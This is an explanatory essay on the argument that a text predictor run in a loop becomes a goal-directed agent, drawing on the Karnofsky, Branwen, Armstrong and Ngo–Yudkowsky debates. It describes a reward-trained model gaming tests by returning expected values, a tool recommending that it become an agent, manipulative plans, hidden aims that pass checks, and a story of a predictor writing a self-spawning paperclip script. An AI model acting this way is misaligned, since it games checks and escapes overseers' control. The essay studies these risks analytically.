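# The argument that a predictor run in a loop becomes a goal-directed optimizer

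## What the argument claims

A language model is a computer program trained on a large body of text to predict how text continues. Some writers on AI safety argue that such a model, which by itself only predicts, becomes a goal-directed optimizer when a little ordinary code is added around it. The code prompts the model for options, picks one, carries it out, feeds the result back to the model and repeats. A popular proposal for keeping AI safe is to build systems that know a great deal but have no aims. If the argument is right, this protects people only until someone adds such code.

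Two terms need fixing first. A predictor is a system that training has shaped only to say what comes next or what will happen. A goal-directed optimizer picks its outputs for their consequences, so that it reaches similar results from many starting points. (Some of the literature says "consequentialist" for this, which has nothing to do with the moral theory of that name.)

### How a language model produces text

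Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, x₁ to xₜ₋₁, the model returns a probability P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) for every possible next token. After "The kettle is" it might give 30% to "boiling", 10% to "on" and tiny shares to tens of thousands of others. In training, developers feed the model real text and adjust its weights, the numbers inside the network, to lower −log P of the actual next token. According to *next token prediction is a misleading term*, the training passages are often tens of thousands of tokens long, and training adjusts the computation on all of those tokens together, so how the model processes an early sentence depends partly on how useful that processing is much later in the passage.

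To generate text, a program draws one token from the model's probabilities, appends it to the text and calls the model again. A page takes several hundred calls. Strictly speaking, this is already a loop, since earlier outputs affect later ones. But nothing in it ranks candidates by their consequences, and it receives no new information from outside.

Training on text alone yields a base model. When asked a question, a base model may answer it or may produce more questions, because lists of questions are also common in text. The assistants that most people know are base models that developers have trained further, first on examples of instructions carried out well and then with reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more probable when they receive a high score from a person or an automatic check. Most agents that companies deploy in 2026 run on these further-trained models. When such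 an agent pursues a goal, the loop, the reward training, or both may be responsible, so its behaviour is poor evidence about what a loop does to a pure predictor.

### A loop in a few lines

Someone who asked on the Effective Altruism Forum *how would a language model become goal directed* was ready to believe that language models could exceed human ability, and still could not see the jump "from outputting text to having behavior". A loop like this one makes the jump:

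```
log = "Goal: a table for four tonight, at about seven."
repeat until the goal is met:
    options = model(log + "List three things to try next.")
    scores  = [model(log + option + "Chance that this works?") for each option]
    best    = the option with the highest score
    result  = carry_out(best)
    log     = log + best + result
```

Here `carry_out` stands for a program that can fill in web forms and send messages. In the first round the model lists three options: book the Italian restaurant through its website, message the Thai restaurant, or ask a neighbour to cook. The code then prompts the model for the chance that each will work, and the model outputs, say, 70%, 50% and 10%. The code picks the Italian restaurant and fills in the form, but the website shows no free table before half past nine. The code adds the choice and the website's response to the log.

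In the second round, the model receives the longer text. After someone finds the Italian restaurant full, a text doesn't usually continue with the same booking, so the new list has different options: take the late table, message the Thai restaurant, or try the Italian restaurant's other branch. Their scores are 15%, 55% and 40%. The code messages the Thai restaurant, which offers a table at 7:15, and the loop stops.

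On each call, the model only continued a text. It kept nothing between calls, because the log is the system's only memory. A programmer wrote the goal into the log's first line and the scoring question. Yet the whole run looks like the work of something trying to get a table. If the Italian restaurant had had room, or the Thai restaurant had been closed, the run would have taken another path and quite likely still have ended with a table.

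### Five premises

The argument takes what happened in this example and claims that it holds for much stronger predictors and much larger goals. It needs five premises:

1. A good predictor contains the knowledge needed to act well.
2. Selecting outputs by their results directs them at a goal.
3. Feedback lets the system correct for disturbances.
4. The added code is small.
5. People gain by adding it.

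The usual argument for premise 1 is that text describes the world, so predicting text well requires some understanding of the world. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of a transcript in which a physics student questions an experienced professor. To predict the professor's answer, a model has to partly work out the physics. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said in a 2023 interview quoted in *The New Atlantis* that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that produced it. Scott Alexander argues in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* that what prediction builds inside a model probably resembles a world model, an internal picture of how things work.

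All of this supports the claim that a predictor contains knowledge, but acting well takes more than knowledge. Training rewards the likely continuation, so when mediocre advice is likely, it is the correct prediction. Knowledge can be in the weights without appearing in the answer, and the prompts and scoring then have to elicit it.

AI researchers Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated a related question online in September 2021. Ngo thought that systems trained mainly to predict would by default lack much of the machinery people use to pursue goals. He offered OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 as some evidence, since it could do a fair amount of reasoning but was not very agentic. Yudkowsky replied that GPT-3 ran on a great many memorized shallow patterns. He suspected that making such models larger would not by itself lead to general intelligence, partly because nobody can run GPT-3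 "at a greater search depth", as one can with MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system. So in 2021, one of the writers most associated with this line of thought doubted premise 1 for pure text predictors. A loop provides roughly the adjustable search he found missing, since its code can ask for thirty options instead of three. Whether a larger search improves results much is an empirical question. Models have since become far more capable than GPT-3, but the strongest have also had reward training, so their success does not establish whether the premise holds for predictors alone.

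Premise 2 is the easiest to state exactly. The predictor proposes options a₁, …, aₖ, a scoring function S gives each a number, and the code outputs the aᵢ for which S(aᵢ) is largest. The predictor's probabilities determine which options turn up, and S determines which one the code outputs, so changing S makes the same predictor, with the same weights, serve a different goal. In the 2021 conversation, Yudkowsky described the abstract form as a search over states for one that gets a high score when passed through a result function and then a result-scoring function. The system pursues whatever S measures, which may differ from what the programmer intended. It also can only pick from what the predictor proposes, so if all the proposals are ordinary, the output will be too.

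(In the restaurant example S is a forecast that the same model makes. It could as well be a test suite, a proof checker or a person's judgement; the general name for whatever scores or accepts a candidate is a verifier.)

Premise 3 concerns the last line of the loop. Without that line, the code would send the Italian restaurant the same form forever. The line lets the system adjust to what happens, which accounts for the "many starting points" in the definition of goal-directedness. Yudkowsky's example was a person who finds food in one environment and finds it again after being moved to another. The loop combines two kinds of optimization, selection (picking the best of several options) and control (steering by what happens along the way).

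A system can have the loop and lack both of these features. In *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, a 2022 story by the pseudonymous writer Veedrac, a user asks a pure text predictor for a better way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model replies with a short shell script. The script calls the model for a list of ideas, calls it again for code that implements each idea, and runs all the code. It never compares the ideas or passes earlier results to later calls, so it has repetition without selection or feedback as defined above. The story then supposes that some calls return code that starts to fill these gaps. One program measures the time remaining and passes it on, another starts recording the results of the programs it spawned in a database, and this better-organized branch shuts the others down. The result is an optimizer, which Veedrac locates in the structure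 of programs and prompts around the model rather than inside it. The story describes a possible path, but every step depends on a model call producing the right improvement without anyone asking for it, and the story offers no evidence that this would happen.

The loop above is seven lines long, which makes premise 4 look true at first, but that count leaves out the systems `carry_out` uses, such as a web browser, a payment system and the restaurant's website.

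On premise 5, Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* says that people want to reach their destination without driving, rather than get good advice on the route. Having a person approve every step also slows the system down, and that delay matters more as the rest of the system gets faster. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, another supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, reports that AI companies are trying to make their models agentic because users want it and investors are excited about it. Its examples of models taking initiative all come from reward-trained models. In one, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned the expected test values instead of solving the programming problem. These examples are evidence about what companies build and sell, but they don't show what a pure predictor would do in the same harness.

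### Three conclusions

People draw at least three different conclusions from these premises, and often slide from one to another.

The weakest claim, or existence claim, is that some looped predictors are goal-directed. It requires premises 2 and 3, but premise 1 only has to hold well enough that the options are worth choosing among. One working example is enough to establish it, even one as simple as a looped predictor that books a restaurant table.

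The nearness claim is stronger. It holds that a predictor is nearly as dangerous as the agent someone could build from it. In the 2021 conversation, Ngo described a system that only writes plans for hypothetical situations. Yudkowsky granted that it might be noticeably less dangerous, though still dangerous, but replied that it becomes the dangerous version, with no change inside, if someone gives it the actual world as its hypothetical. Nate Soares, the moderator, objected on behalf of doubtful listeners that describing a plan is different from executing it. Yudkowsky agreed, but said that the planner was "only one line of outer shell command away from being a Big Scary Thing". A speaker in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* similarly locates the problem in "the actual raw difficulty of the search" for powerful plans. On that view, an oracle, a system that only answers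 questions, also has the problem if its answers are plans that would work.

These remarks concern systems that already search for plans and score them. A text predictor need not do either, so the outer code has to supply the search as well as the execution. The nearness claim then depends heavily on premise 1. If excellent plans are among the model's likely outputs, very little separates the predictor from the agent, but if they are rare or absent, six more lines of code will not produce them. The number of lines also measures only how easily someone can turn the predictor into an agent, not how much harm the predictor can do before then.

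The strongest conclusion, the pressure claim, is a forecast that people will not leave predictors as mere predictors. It rests on premises 4 and 5. Branwen's slogan for it is "tool AIs want to be agent AIs", though the pressure comes from users and markets. The dispute over tool AI (systems that display answers and leave all action to people) is largely about whether people can resist that pressure. The forum questioner returned to the thread in 2026 and found it "blindingly obvious" how people can turn language models into agents.

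The pressure claim is the most far-reaching, but it does not imply the nearness claim. Suppose looped base models were good at booking restaurant tables but failed at anything harder. People would still add the loop to get tables booked, and a base model without one would still be about as harmless as it looks.

### Other routes from prediction to goals

A loop is one way among several to get goal-directed behaviour out of a language model. Paul Christiano, whom Filan (2021) introduced to podcast listeners as a former head of OpenAI's language model alignment team, answered the forum question with a list of five:

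1. The model imitates the behaviour of an agent.
2. People use it to predict which actions would have led to a given outcome, by having it complete a text such as "At 8 pm X happened, because at 7 pm ____".
3. A sufficiently powerful model does some goal-directed thinking in order to predict better, and this carries over to other situations in unpredictable ways.
4. Developers fine-tune the model with reinforcement learning to accomplish a goal.
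5. An outer loop has the model predict the consequences of many actions and selects among the actions on that basis.

The fifth route is the loop above in its purest form. The first matters to the argument almost as much, because the options a base model proposes are drawn from text by and about people pursuing goals. A looped base model may therefore show borrowed agency, which is goal-directed behaviour continued from its sources, even before any code selects among the options. Christiano thought imitation was the most common route when he wrote, and not much of a safety risk as long as the model imitates someone with good aims. He expected people to turn to routes 2, 4 and 5 because they are more productive, especially once models become superhuman, and he thought these routes carry the classic risks.

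Route 2, conditioning on outcomes, puts the goal in the question instead of in a scoring step. The questioner objected that this gives a person or company an oracle without making the model an actor, then saw that route 5 would supply the missing part. Route 4, reinforcement learning, changes the model's weights, so the trained model can have goal-directed tendencies of its own in any loop it runs in.

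Route 3 differs from the others because it would place an optimizer inside a model that had only ever learned to predict. Christiano reasoned that any predictor has to allocate its computation and memory, and that at the limit it may do this better by working out the consequences of its choices than by following fixed habits. Training would then favour predictors that work out those consequences. He called this significantly more speculative than routes 2, 4 and 5, but also the most worrying if it happens, because a model with hidden aims could have a motive to do well on the tests people use to check it. The loop argument does not depend on route 3, since it is meant to hold even if the model on its own has no goals.

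## Tools, agents and the pressure to turn one into the other

Premise 5, that people gain by adding the loop, was already in dispute in 2011. Holden Karnofsky helped run GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors. Donors kept asking him about the Singularity Institute, the charity where Yudkowsky worked on the dangers of advanced AI. Karnofsky took his doubts to Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the institute. Their published exchange, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), began with a phone call and continued through six weeks of emails.

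Karnofsky's question was why a very intelligent program should act at all. If it can calculate how the world would respond to different actions, its programmers can have it report the answer and stop there. He sketched the program in pseudocode, which comes to roughly this:

```
goal = what the user seems to want
for each possible action:
    outcome = predict(action, data)
    score   = how well the outcome meets the goal
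report the action with the highest score
```

A year later, Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, made this into a definition. A tool (1) calculates which action A would maximize some parameter P, given a fixed data set D, and (2) summarizes the calculation for the user, with the likely intermediate outcomes and the other actions that scored well. An agent carries out the same first step and then executes A. His model of a tool was Google Maps, which scores several routes and displays the best one. It has no reason to trick the driver, who can ignore the route or ask for another. (Branwen dates the essay to May 2013, but Karnofsky published it on 11 May 2012.)

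A tool in this sense does more than predict, because it also ranks actions by their forecast results. Someone who builds Karnofsky's tool out of a language model has therefore written most of the restaurant loop, including selection, and would need to add only execution and feedback.

Tallinn noticed this. He asked whether it would be trivial to add a "main loop" that uses the predictor to maximize an explicit goal, and Karnofsky answered "Probably though not definitely." Tallinn also asked whether rival groups would be under pressure to cut the time their systems spend waiting for the next human instruction. Karnofsky agreed that they would, but didn't think it mattered much, because the owner of such a tool could ask it for cures or superweapons straight away and would have every reason not to let it loose. He worried about the owner instead. In the 2012 essay he added that anyone who releases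 an agent to win a race is ignoring ordinary caution, and that the remedy is security measures against such people. This responds to the institute's research programme, but it concedes a good deal to premise 5 because it allows that some people would add the loop.

Yudkowsky answered that building a safe tool would take much the same specialist skills as building a safe agent. One difficulty he described is how the program reports its results. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, can recommend a pawn move, but its full reason is a search tree with billions of positions, which nobody can read. A tool that plans for the real world has the same problem, so it must choose what to tell the user. If it chooses based on how the report will affect the user's beliefs, it is optimizing over a person. One reader gave the example of a program asked for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program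 replies that the patient will certainly die soon, and the patient then commits suicide, which makes the answer accurate and means the solution costs nothing.

Yudkowsky also disputed Karnofsky's claim that practically all software runs as a tool. Computers reallocate memory without user approval, cars adjust their own fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People mostly notice the software they interact with directly. Yudkowsky seems right on the facts, but these systems are narrow, and they also fit Karnofsky's position that people connect software to the world only once they are very confident in it.

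### The slowest step

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes two separate arguments, one about economics and one about intelligence. The economic argument rests on Amdahl's law, which gives the overall speedup of a process when only some of its steps get faster. If steps that take up a fraction p of the time become s times faster, the whole process becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. However large s grows, the overall speedup can't exceed 1/(1 − p), because the other steps still take as long as before.

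Suppose a job takes an hour, with fifty minutes of analysis and ten minutes in which a person checks the result. A program then takes over the analysis and gets steadily faster:

| Speed of the analysis | Total with the check | Total without it | Gain from dropping the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 60 min | 50 min | 1.2 times |
| 10 times faster | 15 min | 5 min | 3 times |
| 100 times faster | 10.5 min | 0.5 min | 21 times |

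At the start, dropping the check would hardly be worth the risk. By the last row, the person accounts for 95% of the time, despite being no slower than before. Branwen concludes that it may be worth replacing the person with a program, even one that is worse in many respects, if it is fast or cheap.

People can also become the weakest step. In advanced chess, the essay's best example, a human and a chess program play as a team. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the humans mainly picked among the program's suggestions. By Branwen's account, from around 2007 teams increasingly won because the opposing humans made mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, and the human contribution has since shrunk largely to preparing openings. People who rarely overrule a program also lose the skill to do so, like drivers who always follow their satnav.

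Amdahl's law concerns steps that must happen one after another, which limits the argument. A firm with a thousand independent jobs can finish more of them per day by hiring more checkers, although each job still takes 10.5 minutes and the firm must pay the extra wages. For some work, the check is never the slow part. One of Branwen's examples of a tool is a program that picks promising drug candidates for doctors to test. If the trials take years, an afternoon of human review adds almost no delay. The pressure is therefore strong in high-frequency trading and weak in drug development, a difference that a general forecast leaves out.

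The essay does include one company, YouTube, that made the switch and reported the result. YouTube had chosen recommendations by predicting the next video a user would watch. It moved to REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that also accounts for each recommendation's later effects. The project's lead author said in 2019 that this was YouTube's largest improvement from a single launch in two years. This is good evidence of demand for agents, but YouTube got its agent by training for reward, so the case does not show that running an unchanged predictor in a loop would have brought as large an improvement.

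Branwen also argues against Karnofsky using Karnofsky's own example, Google Maps. Millions of drivers follow its routes, which changes the traffic, and their phones send the new traffic data back to Google. Google presumably also tests variations of the app on its users to increase usage. Although the software only displays routes, Google Maps acts on the world and receives feedback when viewed as one system with its drivers and its owner.

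### Choosing what to compute

Branwen's other argument, which he considers more important, is that agents will be better than tools even at pure inference, where the only task is to get the right answer. Yudkowsky had suggested something like this when he wrote that a question-answering AI still "needs goals in order to decide how to think", in a post that Karnofsky quotes and calls vague. Branwen supplies the mechanisms, arguing that a system that can choose which data to look at, what to calculate and which experiment to run will learn more from the same effort than one that takes whatever it is given.

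The clearest case is active learning, in which a program picks the examples it learns from. Suppose it has to find an alloy's melting point, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and each test shows only whether the alloy melts at one temperature. If the program picks temperatures at random, it needs on the order of a thousand tests to get within a degree. Ten are enough if it always tests the middle of the remaining range, since each test halves the range and 2¹⁰ is 1,024. In general, for an error of ε, the number of tests drops from order 1/ε to order log(1/ε).

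In bandit problems, named after slot machines, a learner has to find the best option while limiting the harm from trying worse ones. For example, a hospital might have 300 patients and three treatments of unknown quality. A fixed design gives each treatment to 100 patients. An adaptive design might try each on 30, drop one that is clearly worse and divide the other 210 patients between the remaining two, for a total of 135 each. Fewer patients get the bad treatment, and the hospital learns more about the better ones. Branwen thinks agency and intelligence are hard to separate because the same choices improve both results and knowledge.

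Sometimes very little choice is enough. If customers join queues at random, the longest wait grows with the number of queues n like log n / log log n. If each customer looks at two queues and joins the shorter, it grows like log log n / log 2. Leaving out constants, going from a million queues to a trillion raises the first figure from 5.3 to 8.3 and the second only from 3.8 to 4.8. Looking at three queues or more adds little. (The customers can see the queue lengths, of course. A loop that picks the better of two plans has to estimate which is better.)

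These results are solid, but they support less than the essay's title suggests, because Branwen counts many things as actions. These include attention, the mechanism by which a neural network gives more weight to some parts of its input, and the choice of how long to compute before answering. Language models use attention on every token, but that doesn't make them agents in Karnofsky's sense, and someone who wants to keep them as tools doesn't need to limit it. The argument bears on premise 5 only when the useful choices involve acting outside the program, such as running an experiment or searching the internet.

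Karnofsky had foreseen that case. His tool takes its data as fixed, and if more data would help, it reports which data and why. People can then fetch the data, and once particular kinds of request have proved safe, they can let the program carry those out without approval. In the alloy example, a person who runs the ten tests the program recommends gets the whole benefit of active learning. The drawback is the time the person takes, so for outside actions the argument about intelligence largely reduces to the argument about the slowest step.

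Some skills may need far more trials than any person could approve. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict the moves in human games. According to Branwen, playing against itself then took it from professional to superhuman strength and into positions that no human game contained. Models that learn only from human games can also misplay a ladder, a long forced sequence, because good players avoid ladders that fail and the games therefore contain few examples of them. Acting clearly worked better than predicting here, but it did so by changing the network's weights, which the loop argument does not require.

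### A superset that need not win

Branwen also gives a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can do everything a tool can, because it can always decline to act and only give answers, and it has other options as well.

Write V_T for the best result that any tool could achieve on some task and V_A for the best that any agent could achieve. Since every tool counts as an agent that holds back, V_A ≥ V_T. But nobody builds the best possible system. Training leaves the real tool short of its ceiling by some amount L_T, and the real agent by L_A. The real agent wins only if

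V_A − V_T > L_A − L_T,

that is, if its extra options are worth more than the extra trouble of learning to use them.

An agent can have considerable trouble learning when not to act. A customer-service program that can issue refunds as well as answer questions has to learn when not to issue them, and it may give many wrong refunds while learning. Branwen says that the agent needs enough data to learn to stop acting where action doesn't help, and a long enough horizon to benefit from exploration. Branwen also grants that agents are harder to build and may need far more computation to train, and calls reinforcement learning a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch. The essay's claim is about eventual performance as data and computing power grow, whereas a firm choosing between products this year compares what they can do now.

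The proof also leaves out safety. If V measures only success at the task, it barely reflects a rare disaster caused by an action. Karnofsky preferred tools in order to avoid such disasters.

*GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023), by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, compares a language model trained to predict text to a forklift that supplies intelligence to its operator. The operator may be a person, or an agent made from the same model by fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or prompting. In later comments, Barak said he expects people to build agents and find them useful, but he objects to treating tools and agents as competitors for the same job. In his view, intelligence grows with the computation used in training, and a model can take vastly more training steps on existing text than it could if it had to act and wait for a reward each time. He estimated that the predictor accounted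 for 99.9% of the computation behind GPT-3.5, a 2022 model that OpenAI had tuned for conversation, and that a light adapter accounted for the rest.

This is a strong reply to the claim that tools must be less intelligent. Training on static text produced more general ability than one would expect from the essay, in which Branwen wrote that a tool "cannot lift itself up by its bootstraps". However, the 99.9% is a round figure for one generation of models, and developers may spend a larger share on reward training today. The share of computation also doesn't measure how much each kind of training controls what a model does, and a small amount of reward training could have a large effect.

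Barak's view is compatible with almost all of premise 5. If most of the ability is already in the predictor and the adapter is light, making an agent takes little work. But because many agents can use the same predictor, Barak expects many agents with competing aims rather than a single dominant one. He adds that this might not be any safer.

### A tool that recommends itself

Branwen's arguments are about what users and developers gain. Stuart Armstrong's argument, in a July 2014 post called *Tools want to become agents*, would apply even if nobody wanted an agent. Suppose someone asks a highly intelligent tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources at hand. The tool is one of those resources and may well be the most capable, so for almost any goal, the best plan is to turn the tool into an agent that pursues that goal. This step needn't be explicit in the plan. The plan could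 involve copying the software into another design, or getting people to keep coming back for advice and follow it.

A plan to turn the tool into an agent only needs a high score to be chosen, so the tool doesn't have to want anything, despite the title. For the plan to score that well, the options must include uses of the tool itself, the tool must be forecast to do better as an agent, and the score must leave out the risk. A language model that only continues text meets none of these conditions by default, because it gives the likely plan rather than the best one, and most written plans don't involve giving a computer full control. The argument starts to apply when code generates many plans and keeps the one with the best forecast.

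A commenter objected that the user can ask for one finite thing and tell the tool to stop. The reply was that the tool does stop once it has given the plan, but this doesn't limit what the plan contains. The commenter then tried putting the limit into the goal. If the goal is to make a million paperclips and then stop, an agent that makes them forever is a bad plan. But this only rules out agents that never finish, so an agent that makes exactly a million paperclips by whatever means work best still scores well.

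Armstrong's earlier post *Tools versus agents* makes the bolder claim that the tool's plans will be seductive. A person who dislikes where a plan is going will stop following it halfway, so a plan works only if people don't want to stop it, or can't. The tool would then favour plans with attractive summaries, regardless of what the plans would do.

Whether a tool would manipulate its users depends on what it scores. It could estimate how good the outcome would be if someone carried out the plan, or how good it would be if the tool displayed the plan. Google Maps does the first when it estimates how long a route will take, assuming the driver follows it. A persuasive summary doesn't raise a plan's score under that rule, because the tool ignores how people react to the summary. Only the second rule rewards manipulation. Under either rule, the highest-scoring plan can be to turn the tool into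 an agent, so the 2014 argument is stronger than the one about manipulation.

### Whether people can hold the line

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes accepts in *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research* that there will be an incentive to build agents, but denies that this makes oracles pointless. He assumes throughout that someone has worked out how to build an oracle that answers honestly and doesn't manipulate. If the oracle is too weak, people can ask it how to build a better one, or how to build a safe agent, then make the changes themselves.

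Byrnes's main point is about coordination. However good a safe design is, someone will always be tempted to build a more powerful and less safe one, so at some stage people have to agree not to go further. Byrnes thinks the oracle stage is the best place to stop. A rogue employee could make a cautious agent reckless by deleting the code that makes it ask permission, whereas turning an oracle into a reckless agent would take more work. Outsiders could also check a rule that such systems may only put pixels on a screen more easily than rules about how cautious an agent has to be, which would be less clear. He adds, as a reason he says he hates, that an oracle only has to suffice until better ideas about AI replace today's.

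Commenters criticized the clear line. They argued that a person could follow the rule by approving everything the screen shows, without keeping the control the rule was meant to secure. They also expected companies to insist that their latest upgrade was still narrow software and so exempt. Byrnes replied that he had argued only that one agreement would be easier to reach than another, and that this was moot if both were impossible. In 2022 he added a note that the post contains errors and no longer reflects his thinking.

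Language models have weakened his point about the technical barrier. Even at the time, he called the barrier "probably not that high", and the restaurant loop nearly removes it for a model that can already write usable plans and commands. The pixels rule holds up better, because an auditor could see the loop break it as soon as `carry_out` submits a form.

Branwen's forecast that users will come to prefer agents is difficult to refute. Branwen gives no date or share of firms, and allows that regulation or the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the change while the pressure persists. It would be more useful to know where firms have stopped asking a person to approve each step than to count the firms that have agents. If the slowest-step argument is right, we should expect firms to drop this approval first where delays do a lot of harm and mistakes do little, and last where a single mistake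 could ruin the firm.

The agents that companies deploy in 2026 fit Branwen's forecast in one respect, since he expected agents that learn by reinforcement and most of these run on reward-trained models. They also fit Barak's picture, because developers start from a large text predictor. This is a difficulty for premise 5 as it applies to predictors alone. Just adding a loop to a base model was always cheaper, but developers also spent money on reward training, possibly because the loop alone didn't produce an agent worth paying for.

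## How little code is added, and what that shows

Premise 4 is that the added code is small. The seven lines of code in the restaurant example seem to support this. People often describe the addition as "just add a for-loop", but that phrase covers three different additions, each of which requires something different from the predictor.

| Addition | In the restaurant example | What the predictor must supply | Premises needed |
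|---|---|---|---|
| Execution: a line that carries out a finished plan | The program sends every message and booking in the model's first answer | A complete plan that works | 1, in a strong form |
| Feedback: a loop that carries out one step and puts the result into the next prompt | The model receives the log and proposes what to do now that the Italian restaurant is full | A sensible next step, given what has happened | 3, and a weaker form of 1 |
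| Search: a loop that collects several options, scores them and keeps the best | The code compares three options before it sends anything | At least one good option for the scoring to find | 2, and a weaker form of 1 |

The restaurant loop contains execution, feedback and search. Premise 4 is that each is easy to add, and premise 5 is that somebody will want them. Many people who argue from "a few lines" start with execution, which can take one line, and then assume the system also has feedback and search.

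### A planner for hypothetical problems

Yudkowsky's remark about one line of shell command (an instruction to the computer's operating system) comes from his conversation with Ngo on 8 September 2021, and it is about executing plans. Ngo had asked whether a system could plan very well without being goal-directed. He pointed to the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes sight, which recognizes objects without searching for actions. Yudkowsky agreed, but noted that no animal consists of a visual cortex alone. Ngo then asked why a planning system couldn't be as neutral about its plans as the cortex is about the objects it recognizes. Yudkowsky thought this was like asking for water that isn't wet. He reasoned that a plan is a path through time to an outcome, so anything that outputs good plans is picking out outcomes, even if it is a time machine with no thoughts at all.

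Ngo responded with his example of a planner for hypothetical situations. Its plan would work if the situation were real, but unlike an agent, the planner isn't trying to achieve anything in the situation it is actually in.

Yudkowsky replied that someone could give this planner the real world as its hypothetical. He also worried that training on hypothetical problems might not produce a system concerned only with hypothetical problems, just as natural selection for leaving descendants did not produce animals that explicitly aim to do so. And a plan that would kill its readers in the imagined world might also kill its readers in the real one. He wanted people to see the danger in "the structure of planning" rather than in an inner drive.

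The remark about one shell command is fair for this particular planner, because Ngo had stipulated that it already finds plans that work, so only execution is missing. But the conclusion depends mostly on that stipulation. Later in the conversation, Ngo proposed a system that outputs only short, high-level plans, and Yudkowsky offered `echo "Hey Richard, go save the world!"`, a command that prints that sentence, as a perfectly safe example. His point was that the danger depends on how much work the system had to do to find the plan. The example also shows that counting added lines is a poor way to judge the danger, since one line could connect this program to an executor too, and little would happen.

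Three days earlier, Yudkowsky had said that a network like GPT-3 needs more than a way to execute its output. He said that a theorem-proving machine would need an "Alpha-Zero-like outer framework to supply the direction of search", even if its opaque parts worked like GPT-3. (AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that plays board games by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves.) He thought such a machine could plausibly be superhuman at formal proofs without being agentic. So by his account, turning a text predictor into something like Ngo's planner requires adding search, which a shell command that executes the output doesn't do.

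### Plans too long to write down

Execution also requires a finished plan, and for many goals nobody could write one. Soares made this point in the comments on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a dialogue that the writer Raemon published in January 2022 about the Ngo–Yudkowsky exchange. A complete plan for a programme of biology experiments needs a follow-up for every possible result, then another for each result of those follow-ups, and so on. With ten experiments in a row and ten possible results for each, there are ten billion branches. The right response to a surprising result is often to rethink the theory, and the planner would have to do that rethinking in advance, even for results that never occur.

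According to Soares, an oracle given such a problem can report that it found no plan, or run out of memory and time. It can also propose a plan that includes running some reasoner as events unfold, or return one action at a time, with each new observation as input. In the last two cases, he argued, people have to make the reasoner or the repeatedly consulted oracle safe, and calling the system an "oracle" only reassures them.

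Other commenters tested this on chess by asking whether a superintelligence could write a book that lets a beginner beat Magnus Carlsen, then the world champion. The most promising idea was to fill it with forcing lines, sequences of moves that leave the opponent few sensible replies. One commenter, Martin Randall, calculated that if Carlsen gives the expected reply 98% of the time, a line of forty moves goes as written with probability 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%. Replies in real openings are much less predictable. Randall followed one line using game records, some of them Carlsen's own, and found that Black gave the expected reply 73%, 72%, 83%, 100%, 55% and 85% of the time. The product is 20%, so four games in five would have left the book within six moves. The commenter who had proposed forcing lines gave up the idea.

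A chess program avoids this problem by choosing each move after the opponent has moved. Goals like these therefore require feedback, and a line of code that executes a finished plan isn't enough. (Soares allowed that some goals may be different. He thought it plausible that an enormous amount of fast trial and error could cure cancer.) Feedback takes little more code than execution, but the predictor now has to give a usable answer hundreds of times in a row, in situations that its own earlier answers helped to create. By the same arithmetic, if each of forty steps has a 2% chance of an error that the system can't undo, the run will fail more often than not.

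### Where a hard task becomes a dangerous one

Raemon's dialogue used curing cancer as an example of a task so hard that any plan for it would probably be dangerous. In the comments on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, Ngo replaced the cancer cure with other tasks: beating a chess grandmaster, writing a Shakespeare-level poem, proving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company, and so on up to taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same structure for each task, but it clearly fails for chess, and Ngo was willing to accept it for taking over the galaxy. Its structure alone therefore can't show whether it holds for curing cancer.

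One commenter suggested that the danger depends on how hard a task is and how entangled it is with the real world. Ngo asked why the danger should begin at that level of difficulty, rather than at half or ten times that level. He agreed that a highly agentic system would do any of these tasks better, but asked how agentic the first system able to do each task would have to be. Evolution shaped humans for things like building civilizations, and they are still badly suited to mathematics. A system trained on science might instead do groundbreaking research while remaining comparatively poor at gaining power.

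This objection applies equally to the inference from short code. Connecting a chess program to a chess website takes a few lines and produces a program that plays chess on a website. Garrett Baker, another commenter, replied that chess is safe because programmers can describe every possible move and say exactly what counts as winning. A system that plans in the open world has no such boundary. That seems right, and it suggests looking at what the added line accepts rather than its length. The `carry_out` line is equally long whether it accepts only legal chess moves or any program.

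### The paperclip script

The line in Veedrac's story accepts any program. The model in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* has better intuitions than any human who ever lived, but it has no wants and no memory between calls, and one call allows the equivalent of perhaps ten seconds of human thought. It has no information about the date or the machine it runs on. Its makers trained it mostly to predict text and then fine-tuned it lightly, leaving most of its parameters fixed, so it is almost a pure predictor.

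The user wants a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model's first answer is to buy them online. The model outputs the script only after the user asks for a better way. The script calls the model once for ideas, then makes further calls for code to carry them out. It begins every prompt with a short passage stating that the prompt is part of a script for getting the most paperclips by tomorrow and explaining how to call the model again. It runs the returned code immediately with `eval`, a command that executes whatever text it receives.

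The model needed no hidden motive to write this script. As Veedrac explains, it only had to recognize that language models can write simple programs and that the helpful adviser it was imitating would know this. It had to make up the command for calling itself, because it had no information about how its owners run it.

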